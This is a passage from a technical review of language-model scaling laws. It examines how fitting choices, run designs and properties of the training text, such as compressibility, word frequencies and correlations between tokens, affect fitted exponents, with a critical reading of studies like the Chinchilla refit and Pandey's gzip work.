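The curves look alike because the slope of the total loss depends on both the exponent and the reducible loss. Plotted against the natural logarithm of N, the loss falls at a rate of p(L − E). At 1 billion parameters, this rate is 0.20 × 0.317 for the first law and 0.10 × 0.629 for the second, or about 0.063 for both. In a fit with a lower floor, more of the loss is reducible, so a smaller exponent gives the same slope.

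The two laws can be told apart only by the bend in the curve, which is slight. Over two tenfold increases in size, the loss drops by 0.185 and then 0.117 under the first law, and by 0.163 and then 0.129 under the second. With exact measurements, these drops would be enough to find the exponent p, since the ratio of the second drop to the first is 10^−p. But if the middle loss of the first law were measured just 0.01 too high, the same calculation would give an exponent of 0.14 and a floor of 0.87. Errors of this size are common. Ghorbani and colleagues saw variations of about 0.003 between repeated runs, but Bansal and colleagues saw up to 2% on small datasets, which would be 0.026 here.

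Leaving out the floor is the same as setting it to zero. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, this can easily make the fitted exponent less than half its proper value.

### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

Something similar happened with the best-known fit in the field. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of a point to within about 0.01. They then refitted the two-variable law without five runs that had unusually high losses and fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. The last two columns of the table give the losses each set of constants predicts for a small model and for one the size of Chinchilla.

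| Fit | E | α | B | β | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Refit to 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 2.53 | 1.97 |
| Refit with the other five runs | 1.89 | 0.345 | 12,530 | 0.452 | 2.53 | 2.01 |

All three laws make similar predictions for the small model, although B varies 30-fold. The change in β from 0.285 to 0.366 is larger than the range of data exponents among the filtered web texts in the previous section (0.16 to 0.23), even though these runs all used the same training mixture. Adding five runs to the 240 already in the fit then changed β by about as much again.

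The original constants were off mainly because the fitting program averaged the penalty over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the values so small that the search stopped before reaching the best fit. The same fault made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent a, which governs the best number of parameters, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that the original precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. Even in their own fit to all 245 runs, the standard error of B is 61,650, about five times the estimate.

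*Neural Scaling Universality* drops the runs with too little training from the same reconstructed set and fits the rest with both exponents fixed at one third. It reports good agreement and treats 0.28 and 0.37 as close to one third. But if one set of runs is compatible with all three values, fits of this kind can't rule out real differences of similar size between texts.

### Runs that cannot separate the constants

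Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of runs. If every model has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, k, then D = kN and the two-variable law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

If α and β are equal, the last two terms merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α. The losses then determine only the sum in brackets, so any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that A and B are still hard to separate from the runs when the exponents are close but not equal. Their measure of this difficulty grows as the inverse square of the gap between α and β.

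They also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, to compare two experimental designs. One used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a grid of ten model sizes and 12 amounts of data. The narrow design fitted its own runs more closely, but the grid predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. For Wikipedia text, the best number of parameters was estimated to grow as C^0.36 with the narrow design and as C^0.68 with the grid. The text was the same in both cases, yet these exponents differ by more than the 0.299 and 0.477 that Ardalani and colleagues found for different filters.

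Neither Wikipedia value is trustworthy, because the grid's fitted floor was zero. The advantage of a grid may also be smaller for larger models. When Kricheli and colleagues drew both kinds of design from published training runs, the grids did better in only about half of the comparisons at their main threshold.

The same problem arises in comparing texts and in comparing optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fits a separate law for each optimizer and finds that A is strongly correlated with α, and B with β. Small changes in the losses could alter the exponents considerably, so the paper advises against comparing exponents from separate fits. Videau and colleagues likewise found that quite different constants gave nearly identical fits, and that the other constants easily shift to offset a change in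 the floor.

### Floors that fall to zero

The constants for filtered and rewritten web text are just as closely correlated. Among the filtered texts of Ardalani and colleagues, the rank correlation was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. Among the rewritten texts, the figures were 0.93 and 0.97.

Part of the correlation between A and α is a consequence of the formula. A is the reducible loss the law predicts for a model with a single parameter, far smaller than any model tested. If the data determine the curve near 1 billion parameters, raising α by 0.1 means multiplying A by 10^0.9, or about 8. A real difference in exponents would therefore produce the same correlation. Reporting the reducible loss at a model size within the measured range would be more informative than reporting A.

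The fitted floors are more worrying. In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues fitted the law to 299 combinations of training and test text, with about 40 runs for each. The floor was below 0.1 in 59% of them, although no ordinary text is that predictable. Some of the plotted floors are dozens of orders of magnitude smaller. Floors below 0.1 appeared in 82% of the combinations with fewer than 30 runs, but in only 26% of those with more than 45. The rate was above 90% for test sets of code, foreign languages and academic papers. In one case where the training and test text came from the same source, the floor fell to zero unless the runs included models with at least 2 billion parameters and at least 5 billion training tokens.

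Setting the loss floor to zero lowers the fitted exponent, so one training text could appear to scale more slowly than another simply because its runs stopped earlier or because the test text resembled it less.

Ardalani and colleagues tried several remedies. A Bayesian fit, which starts from assumptions about plausible constants, kept the floors above zero but predicted left-out runs much worse than simply guessing the average loss would have. A law with seven constants did about as well as their preferred solution, which keeps the usual five and adds a penalty when the floor strays from a target:

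E_target = 0.05 (H + K) ln 2

H is the entropy of the token frequencies in the test text, and K measures how far the training text's token frequencies differ from those of the test text. The penalty is stronger when the two texts are less alike. Adding it cut the share of near-zero floors from 59% to 3.3%. The filters still had different constants across the test sets, so the researchers conclude that the differences are not just artefacts of the fitting.

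This strengthens their case but doesn't settle it. They chose the factor of 0.05 to bring the target into a realistic range, and a different factor would have given different floors and therefore different exponents. K depends on the training text, so each filter has its own target, which could itself create differences between exponents. The agreement across test sets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same models produced all the losses, so one badly trained model would distort every fit for its filter.

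### Differences in method that look like differences in data

The dispute over how to divide computation (C) between parameters and data shows how much method can matter. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.88, or C^0.73 after a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed between updates. Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. Some researchers thought the difference might partly come from the training data.

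In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with over 900 training runs. They used OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan and colleagues' training text, and RefinedWeb, which resembles about half of Hoffmann and colleagues' mixture. They started from a set-up close to Kaplan and colleagues' and changed the method step by step. The table gives the exponent a after each step.

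| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the learning-rate warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, without lowering the rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The exponents for the two texts never differ by more than 0.03, while the changes in method lowered the exponent by about 0.34. The output layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities, accounts for a large share of the computation in small models, so ignoring it distorts the curve for those models. The warm-up, during which the learning rate gradually rises, was so long that it took up most of the small models' useful training.

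Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, obtained much of the gap from a calculation alone. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens as lists of numbers. Let N_e be the number of parameters without embeddings. From the Chinchilla models, they estimated the total as

N = N_e + 47,491 N_e^(1/3)

By this formula, embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters, but only 1% of one with 10 billion. Pearce and Song rewrote the refitted Chinchilla law, for which a is 0.51, in terms of N_e and used it to simulate losses for models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. A power law fitted to these losses gave a = 0.78, or 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants.

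The same calculation largely explained another discrepancy. Kaplan and colleagues had reported an exponent of 0.057 for the fall in loss with computation, whereas the Chinchilla fits imply 0.155 to 0.178 for the reducible loss. Leaving out the embeddings and the loss floor, and using only the smaller model sizes, lowered the Chinchilla exponent to between 0.066 and 0.069. A nearly threefold difference between published exponents therefore mostly disappeared without any change in the training text. But both reconciliations concern ordinary prose, so they do not rule out a larger effect for code or for another language.

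#### Counting parameters and tuning the training

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the rule for counting parameters can change a fitted exponent. When the same constant was added to every parameter count in the Chinchilla data, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 as the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million. Multiplying every count by a constant changed only A. Adding a constant changes α because it alters the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones, which bends the curve.

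Embeddings act much like a constant added to the parameter count N, and their number grows with the vocabulary. Changing the tokenizer for a new language can therefore change N as well as the tokens, which may partly explain why new vocabularies reversed the order of English and French in ATLAS. In the smallest model listed by Ardalani and colleagues, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the input and output embeddings make up 84% of the parameters, compared with 12% in the 8-billion-parameter model. This applies to all their texts, so it doesn't favour one filter over another, but it makes their α hard to compare with values from other studies.

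They also used one peak learning rate for every model size. If the best rate depends on the text as well as the size, using a single rate would make some texts appear to scale better than others. The effect is probably small for similar texts, since the settings that Porian and colleagues tuned on RefinedWeb also worked on OpenWebText2.

Repeated data can cause a similar confusion. The DeepSeek report gave a = 0.578 for OpenWebText2 and attributed the high value to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues found 0.52 on the same dataset. They suspect that the DeepSeek models were trained on its 30 billion tokens more than once, though they did not test this.

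Readers often can't check for such problems. Of the 51 papers that *(Mis)Fitting* surveys, 15 do not explain how they counted parameters or operations, and 23 do not describe how they optimized the fit. Among the surveyed papers that give their number of data points, most used fewer than 50.

### What a convincing test needs

To compare two training datasets, researchers should train the same grid of model sizes and token counts on each, without repeating data and with training settings tuned for each model size. The grid needs a wide spread of tokens per parameter. According to a rule from Kricheli and colleagues, 20 runs split between ratios of 20 and 400 tokens per parameter are enough to separate A from B, but ratios of 20 and 100 may not be. Every model should be evaluated on the same test sets, with loss measured in bits per byte. Two languages cannot share a test set, so the best substitute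 is probably a set of translated documents, with the loss summed over each document.

The researchers should then fit all the texts together twice, once with the same α and β for every text and once with separate α and β for each. Each text keeps its own E, A and B in both fits. For the 23 web texts in the filtering study, the fit with shared exponents would have 71 constants and the fit with separate exponents would have 115. If separate exponents barely improve the predictions for left-out runs, there is little reason to believe that the exponents differ. Fernandes and colleagues made a similar comparison for mixture weights. Equally good predictions would not prove that the exponents are equal, so the paper should also give a confidence interval for the difference between them.

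A common way to get such an interval is to resample the runs many times and refit the law each time. The interval can be too narrow if each search for the best constants stays close to its starting point, as happened with the Chinchilla intervals. The standard procedure in *Ambiguous Fits* starts from 4,500 combinations of constants but keeps only the best result. Reporting the nearly equal results as well would show how far the exponent can move without making the fit noticeably worse. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), which concerns networks built from many specialist parts, uses both resampling and a comparison of fits from different starting points. Resampling gave a narrow interval for one exponent, 0.91 to 0.95, but refitting from 400 new starting points showed that several other constants could change together with almost no effect on the fit.

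It is also worth repeating the analysis with different floors, as *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* does with 0.593 and 0.638 bits per byte. The higher value is the lowest loss measured, so the true floor cannot be above it.

The strongest check is to predict the loss of larger models that were left out of the fit. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends doing this with several runs from different random starting points, because uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further a forecast reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that errors with a consistent pattern suggest that the formula is wrong. The two invented laws at the start of this section give losses of 1.126 and 1.097 for a model with 100 billion parameters. That gap is more than twice as large as any gap between the two laws from 100 million to 10 billion parameters.

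## Which properties of text predict the differences

Web pages and Python programs differ in vocabulary, repetition, syntax and much else, so comparing them cannot show which property changes the scaling law. A few researchers have instead varied or measured one property at a time, using artificial languages, simplified English and word counts.

### Text that is easy or hard to compress

*gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) trained models on artificial languages. A program generates text in each language from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols. In a grammar for English, one rule might replace "noun phrase" with "article, noun", and another might replace "noun" with "dog". The program starts with one symbol and replaces each symbol using one of its rules, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, until only tokens remain.

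Pandey built six grammars of increasing complexity, choosing their rules at random within set limits. The simplest had 3 replaceable symbols and 20 tokens, with at most two rules per symbol and two items per rule. The most complex had 100 replaceable symbols and 2,000 tokens, with up to 100 rules per symbol and 30 items per rule.

Pandey measured complexity with gzip, a standard compression program, so that the same measure would also work for real text. Gzip shortens repeated sequences and gives common symbols shorter codes. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so text with a higher ratio is harder to compress. The ratio rose from 0.11 for the simplest grammar to 0.61 for the most complex.

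For each grammar, Pandey combined six model sizes, from 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with six amounts of text, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and fitted the two-variable law. The paper lists constants for five fits. The printed floors and coefficients appear to be natural logarithms, since four of the five floors are negative and a loss cannot be negative. The table converts them back to ordinary values.

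| Compression ratio | Floor | α | β | Data term at 10 million tokens | Best N grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.005 | C^0.55 |
| 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.04 | C^0.55 |
| 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.45 | C^0.39 |
| 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.55 | C^0.40 |
| 0.60 | 3.23 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 3.56 | C^0.20 |

The data exponent falls the most, from 1.31 to 0.14. The model exponent also falls, but mainly in the last row, and without that row its trend would be half as steep. The floor shows no clear trend. It fell to zero in one fit, which Pandey evidently left out of its trend line.

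Pandey reports that A and B also fall as the text gets harder to compress. B is the data term for a single token of training, far outside the tested range, so a lower B doesn't mean that harder text has an advantage. At 10 million tokens, the data term is about 700 times as large for the hardest text as for the easiest.

Because β falls faster than α as text gets harder to compress, the best use of extra computation shifts from parameters to data. With 100 times as much computation, the best model would be about 13 times as large for the easiest text, but 2.5 times as large for the hardest. Pandey summarises the trend with two straight lines, α = 1.16 − 0.87H and β = 1.55 − 2.34H, where H is the compression ratio. The lines cross at about H = 0.27. The line for β reaches zero at H = 0.66, where more data would no longer help, so it cannot hold for text much harder to compress than the hardest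 grammar's.

A bigger concern is that most of the runs used very little data for their model size. Only one of the 36 combinations of model and data reached the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and 23 had fewer than 0.4. In the Chinchilla refit, five runs with so little data were enough to change β from 0.37 to 0.45. Pandey's constants may therefore describe how quickly models learn each language early in training more than how they improve later.

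#### Is compressibility the cause?

Vocabulary size rose 100-fold across the six grammars, so it could explain the trend as well as compressibility does. Pandey built four more grammars with 300-token vocabularies, varying only the other settings. Their compression ratios ran from 0.11 to 0.47, and the constants followed the ratio even more closely than before. This is good evidence that vocabulary size alone does not explain the trend.

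The control is less helpful for determining the optimal split between model size and data. Pandey writes that α fell more steeply than β this time, and interprets this as the same shift towards data. But the optimal model size N grows with compute C as C^(β/(α + β)), so a steeper fall in α would favour larger models unless β was already well below α.

Another control used three grammars with quite different settings but similar compression ratios, between 0.32 and 0.40. The constants did not change significantly, but with only three grammars, a moderate change could easily have gone unnoticed.

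#### Real text and code

Pandey also compressed samples of real text and found that code compresses much better than natural language. The trend from the grammars suggests that code should favour larger models over more data. In preliminary runs on HTML, C and Python, models needed slightly more computation for the languages that were harder to compress, but Pandey did not fit scaling laws to these runs. The paper estimates that a better split of computation between model size and data could match StarCoder, a code model, with 24% less computation, but this estimate is extrapolated from artificial grammars.

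Later results for real code suggest the opposite. Luo and colleagues found that 150 tokens per parameter worked better than 20, and by their fit the best N grows only as C^0.38. They also consider code repetitive, but argue that this increases the need for data, because a model that has learned the common patterns has to read much more code to come across a new one. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.53 for code and 0.50 for web pages differ in the direction Pandey expects, but only slightly.

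Part of the conflict may come from Pandey's measure, which compresses one sequence at a time. This detects repetition within a sequence but misses idioms that recur across thousands of files. Repetition between files strongly affects how much a model gains from another billion tokens.

### Random walks and simplified English

Many explanations of scaling laws assume power laws in the text. To test whether these are necessary, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained models on data that had none. They randomly placed about 50,000 links between 8,192 points, each representing a token, and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing among the current point's links with equal probability. All the tokens are about equally common, and each depends only on the one before it, so the model just has to learn which points are linked.

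The losses of small two-layer models still followed power laws, with α = 1.03 and β = 0.75. The best exponential curve had 7 times the squared error of the power law across model sizes and 24 times across data sizes. For real English text, the ratios were 11 and 53. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data contain none, although the fit was less clear-cut than for English.

A power law in D is not very surprising here, because even a program that only counted how often each point followed each other point would produce one. Its reducible loss would be proportional to 1/D, since its estimates would become more accurate with more examples. The neural networks improved more slowly than this.

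The exponents also depended on the size of the graph. On a smaller graph with 1,000 points and 5,000 links, α was 0.67 instead of 1.03, even though there were far fewer links to learn. Adding power laws to the data had mixed effects. The fit for model size was slightly worse on a graph where a few points have very many links than on the ordinary random graph.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial task on which the loss did not follow a clear power law. They trained models on arithmetic problems of ten lengths, all equally common. The models learned the short problems first and the long ones last, and the average loss fell in a nearly straight line. This does not directly contradict the random-walk result, because Wang and colleagues tracked the loss of one model during training, whereas Barkeshli and colleagues compared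 the final losses of many models. The two experiments suggest that data with evenly distributed difficulty can produce curves of quite different shapes.

#### From word pairs to real English

Barkeshli and colleagues then simplified English in stages. The simplest version was bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities counted from educational web pages. They generated the intermediate versions with one- and two-layer language models trained on the same pages. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer models trained on each version, together with an approximate floor.

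| Training text | Floor | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer model | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer model | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text, same training set-up | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Real text, standard set-up | 3.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The paper describes α as falling steadily as the text becomes more like real English, while β stays near 0.5. In the matched comparison, however, α stops falling at the text from the two-layer model. Real text has a lower α only in the last row, where the researchers also used a different method of scaling the initial weights and learning rates, a longer context and larger batches. The large drop between bigram text and everything else is clear. A two-layer model may also be unable to learn much of what distinguishes real English from its imitations.

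These results conflict with a simple reading of Pandey's. Among the artificial grammars, the least predictable text had the lowest exponents, but here the least predictable text, with a floor of 5.40, has the highest α. Pandey also defines unpredictable text as more complex, while Barkeshli and colleagues define it as simpler.

Exponents may depend on the structure a model has to learn, whereas a text's unpredictability also comes from chance. Bigram text is hard to predict because many words can follow any given word, but its only patterns are between neighbouring words. Text from a large grammar is also hard to predict, but it follows many nested rules. If this explanation is right, a compression ratio predicts exponents only among texts where chance and structure increase together, as they did in Pandey's grammars. However, the two sizes of random graph do not fit the simple rule that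 less to learn means a higher exponent.

### Word frequencies

According to Zipf's law, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. The second most common word in a large collection occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) notes that the pattern appears in almost all languages. More generally, the frequency of the word with rank r is proportional to

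1/r^z

where z is the Zipf exponent. The larger z is, the faster frequencies fall.

Several theories derive the exponents of the scaling law from z. Ardalani and colleagues tested this on 12 of their filtered versions of a web crawl by comparing each version's measured z with its fitted α and β. They reported correlations of −0.37 with α and −0.005 with β, though the values in their table give −0.31 and 0.06. Two versions with almost the same z, about 1.394, had data exponents of 0.24 and 0.18.

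Ardalani and colleagues conclude that word frequencies alone do not explain the exponents, and suggest that patterns of several words or of concepts might explain them better. Their conclusion is reasonable for these texts, but the test was weak. With only 12 points, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.57. Errors in the fitted exponents would also make any real relationship look weaker.

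All 12 versions came from the same English web crawl, and z ranged only from 1.06 to 1.39. Even so, the most common word would be about 1,500 times as frequent as the thousandth at the low end and 15,000 times at the high end. Across the versions, α varied only from 0.34 to 0.43 and β from 0.18 to 0.25. A test that included code, several languages or technical documents could give a different answer.

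Ardalani and colleagues expected removing duplicates to lower z, but it rose from 1.09 to 1.16 when they removed exact duplicates, and to 1.39 when they removed near-duplicates as well. Most of the smaller subsets had a higher z than the text they came from, so the amount of text may have influenced the estimate. A single exponent is also a rough summary. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) points out that real plots of frequency against rank often consist of segments with different slopes.

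Word frequencies do predict scaling in a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous one. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) derives how this model's error should depend on its size and on z, and the predictions closely matched experiments on Wikipedia articles and web pages. The model cannot use longer patterns, so it makes sense that word frequencies matter more for it than for a large language model. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts β from statistics of how tokens depend on earlier context.

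### Uniform documents and rare words

These experiments are relevant to Caillaut and colleagues' conjectures that, in financial translation, uniform wording made key investor documents easy to translate and rare, specialised words made regulatory documents harder. Their study tested neither conjecture, and no later study appears to have tested them on the same documents.

#### Uniform wording

Fixed wording should lower the floor. The results with simplified English are consistent with this, since text with more structure to exploit had a lower floor. Pandey's floors are too erratic to add much evidence.

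Uniform wording may also raise the exponents. The grammars with the fewest rules had the largest α and β, and Ghorbani and colleagues found larger exponents for translated German, which is more regular than original German. A curve for key investor documents would then start lower and flatten out sooner. But Pandey trained separate models for each language, whereas the financial curves come from one family of models trained on a mixture. Those curves therefore also depend on what the models learned from other documents.

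#### Rare words

Rare words should mainly affect the reducible loss, and there is evidence on this from real text. Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens of held-out text while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a token typically stays high at first, drops over a short stretch of training and then levels off. On average, the drop came later for rarer tokens and for tokens that require a longer context. The drop came early in books and web pages and latest in code, but its typical size was within 5% of the overall median in every domain.

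Suppose that every token in regulatory documents took twice as much training data to learn. Replacing D with D/2 in the data term gives

B/(D/2)^β = 2^β B/D^β

so the coefficient would rise, by 23% if β is 0.3, and the exponent would stay the same. The exponent would fall only if the delay were proportionally longer for the tokens that the model learns last, for example because the documents contain an unusually long tail of ever rarer terms. The word-frequency test found no clear sign of such an effect, but its texts were all ordinary web pages.

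*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Chung and Kim, 2025) measured the loss on rare words directly. For a model with 85 million parameters trained on about 10 billion tokens, the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words was 11.2. This fell to 10.2 with three times as much data, and to 9.7 with a model about five times as large. Much of the loss on rare words is therefore reducible, as the conjecture requires.

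However, rare words have a limited effect on the average loss because they make up little of the text. In Chung and Kim's experiments, the 2,500 most frequent words accounted for about three quarters of the total loss. With the larger training set, the average loss was about 3.0, so one extra rare word in every hundred would raise it by roughly 0.07. The effect would probably be smaller in translation, where the source sentence indicates which term to use. Regulatory documents would need many more rare words than other documents for rare words to explain a large gap.

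Researchers could easily check both conjectures with the six existing models. If rare words explain why regulatory documents are harder, most of the gap should disappear when researchers compare the loss on common words only. To test the effect of uniform wording, they could measure the loss on the fixed phrases of key investor documents separately from the loss on the details that differ between funds. If uniform wording is the reason, the fixed phrases should have a much lower loss, and the remaining text should be about as hard as other financial writing.

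## Whether theory ties the exponent to the data

Measured exponents are too uncertain to show on their own whether they depend on the text. A theory could help by deriving the exponent instead of fitting it, but the existing theories disagree. In several, some property of the data determines the exponent, so it should generally differ between languages and domains. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that the exponents follow from how language models are built and trained, and that the text affects only the coefficients and the loss floor.

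### Rare items

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a very simple learner whose error can follow a power law. The data are separate items, each with a fixed label. The learner memorises the label of every item it sees, so it makes an error exactly when an item is new.

Suppose the item of rank r has a frequency p_r proportional to 1/r^z, as in Zipf's law, with z above 1. After D examples, the chance that the learner has never seen this item is (1 − p_r)^D. The average error is therefore

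error = Σ p_r (1 − p_r)^D

The factor (1 − p_r)^D is close to 0 for items much more common than 1/D and close to 1 for items much rarer than that. The learner therefore knows the items down to roughly the rank R at which the frequency equals 1/D. Setting 1/R^z proportional to 1/D shows that R grows as D^(1/z). The remaining error is the combined frequency of all the rarer items, which is proportional to

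1/R^(z−1) = 1/D^((z−1)/z)

The data exponent is therefore β = (z − 1)/z. Halving the error takes about 20 times as much data if z is 1.3 (β = 0.23), but about 4 times as much if z is 1.9 (β = 0.47). A smaller z means a longer tail of rare items, and the learner needs more data to learn them.

Not every distribution gives such exponents. With a finite number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially, and if frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. Hutter points out that a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters normally has a data exponent of 1/2 or 1. Neural networks usually have lower exponents, so he conjectures that the data contain more than any finite model could capture.

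Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, extended the argument to learners that must see an item k times to learn it. D/k then replaces D, which leaves the exponent unchanged and multiplies the coefficient by k^((z−1)/z). For example, when z = 1.5, a learner that must see each item eight times instead of once has twice the error at every large D.

In the rare-item model, the exponent changes only if the tail becomes longer or shorter, for instance because a filter removes unusual subjects. Random noise that spoils a fixed share of the examples would only raise the coefficient, as Bansal and colleagues found for translation.

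For model size, Zou and colleagues assume that a model with N parameters can hold about N^g items, with g no larger than 1. The exponent is then α = g(z − 1), so α and β should rise and fall together. In the fits of Ardalani and colleagues, however, removing offensive pages from a web crawl raised α and lowered β. The new β of 0.18 implies z = 1.22, so α should be at most 0.22, but the fitted α is twice that. This is evidence against the theory only if the fitted α is right, which is doubtful. Zou and colleagues tested their formulas only on an artificial task with 1,000 tokens.

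#### What counts as an item

If the items are words, the most obvious choice, z is close to 1 and β would be almost zero. Hutter notes that the formula breaks down at z = 1, because frequencies proportional to 1/r cannot add up to one over infinitely many items. The data exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported would require z = 1.39. Facts, phrases or skills might have such frequencies, but they are hard to count independently of the model's performance, which makes the theory hard to refute.

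Word frequencies did not work as a substitute in the filtered web texts of Ardalani and colleagues. The word frequencies would imply data exponents from 0.06 to 0.28, but the fitted exponents varied much less and did not follow the implied ones.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. They generated sentences from artificial grammars like Pandey's, but with a fixed number of levels, where each symbol turns into a pair of symbols from the level below. At one level, the frequencies of the replacement rules followed a power law. When networks had to name the starting symbol, the learning curve had the exponent (z − 1)/z, as in the rare-item model, but only after a long initial phase. When networks had to predict the last token, the rule frequencies affected the details of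 the curve and its floor but not its exponent.

The exponent for predicting tokens came from the hierarchy instead. With more data, a network can detect fainter correlations and so reconstruct higher levels of the sentence. The main experiment had 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol. By the paper's formulas, each further level requires 8² = 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining reducible loss to a quarter (8/32). Since 64^(1/3) = 4, β is 1/3. The measured losses agreed with this exponent both when all the rules were equally common and when each symbol used only one rule.

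Language models also predict tokens, so this is a serious problem for the rare-item account. But the exponent still depends on the data. With 64 symbols and eight rules, the same formulas give β = 1/2. Real sentences are less regular than sentences generated by such rules, and their meaning can depend on context in ways that such a tree cannot represent.

### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan's theory is geometric and mainly concerns model size. A model can approximate a smooth function by storing the function's value at evenly spaced points. Halving the spacing takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The error therefore falls as 1/N^(1/d), where N is the number of stored values.

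Real data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and that part, called the data manifold, can have far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Hutter reports that Sharma and Kaplan replaced the number of input variables with the dimension of the data as represented in the network's second-to-last layer. If Python code varied in half as many independent ways as novels, its exponent for model size would be twice as large.

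This dimension is measured inside a trained network, so it is not a property of the text alone. The argument also treats data as points in a continuous space. Zou and colleagues object that such methods often overlook the separate patterns in natural data, some of which are more common than others.

### How far back a model can look

In a later study, Cagnetta and colleagues derived the data exponent from two statistics of real text. They assume that a model with more training data improves mainly by learning to use words further back in the text.

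The derivation begins with correlations between tokens. For each pair of tokens, the researchers take the probability that the two occur at a distance of n and subtract the probability expected if they were independent. These differences form a matrix, whose largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. This value falls roughly as 1/n^q.

A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In a sample of D tokens, chance fluctuations have a size of about 1/√D. The model can therefore use tokens up to the distance n at which 1/n^q equals 1/√D, which means that

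n grows as D^(1/(2q))

The other statistic is the entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it. This is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach with that much context. It approaches its final value roughly as 1/n^h. Inserting the distance from the previous step gives

L − E is proportional to 1/D^(h/(2q))

so β = h/(2q). A larger h means that distant tokens are more informative, and a smaller q means that less data is needed to detect their influence. Text whose correlations fade slowly should therefore have a larger exponent, as long as h is the same.

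The formula holds only if models quickly learn to use the tokens within reach well. If they learn this slowly, the speed of that learning sets the exponent, which may then depend on the architecture. To check the assumption, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how fast predictions from up to 12 tokens of context improved on TinyStories, and found that they improved faster than the overall loss, as the formula requires.

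#### Predicted and measured exponents

The theory has no constants to fit to the learning curves. The researchers tested it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText. They trained separate models on different amounts of each dataset and tuned the settings for each amount. The measured ranges below are 95% intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
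| Entropy exponent h | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent q | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured β, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured β, all points used | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

The predictions are accurate, especially for the smaller datasets. On TinyStories, the measured exponent gradually falls as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the theory to fail once the useful distance approaches the longest context the model can read.

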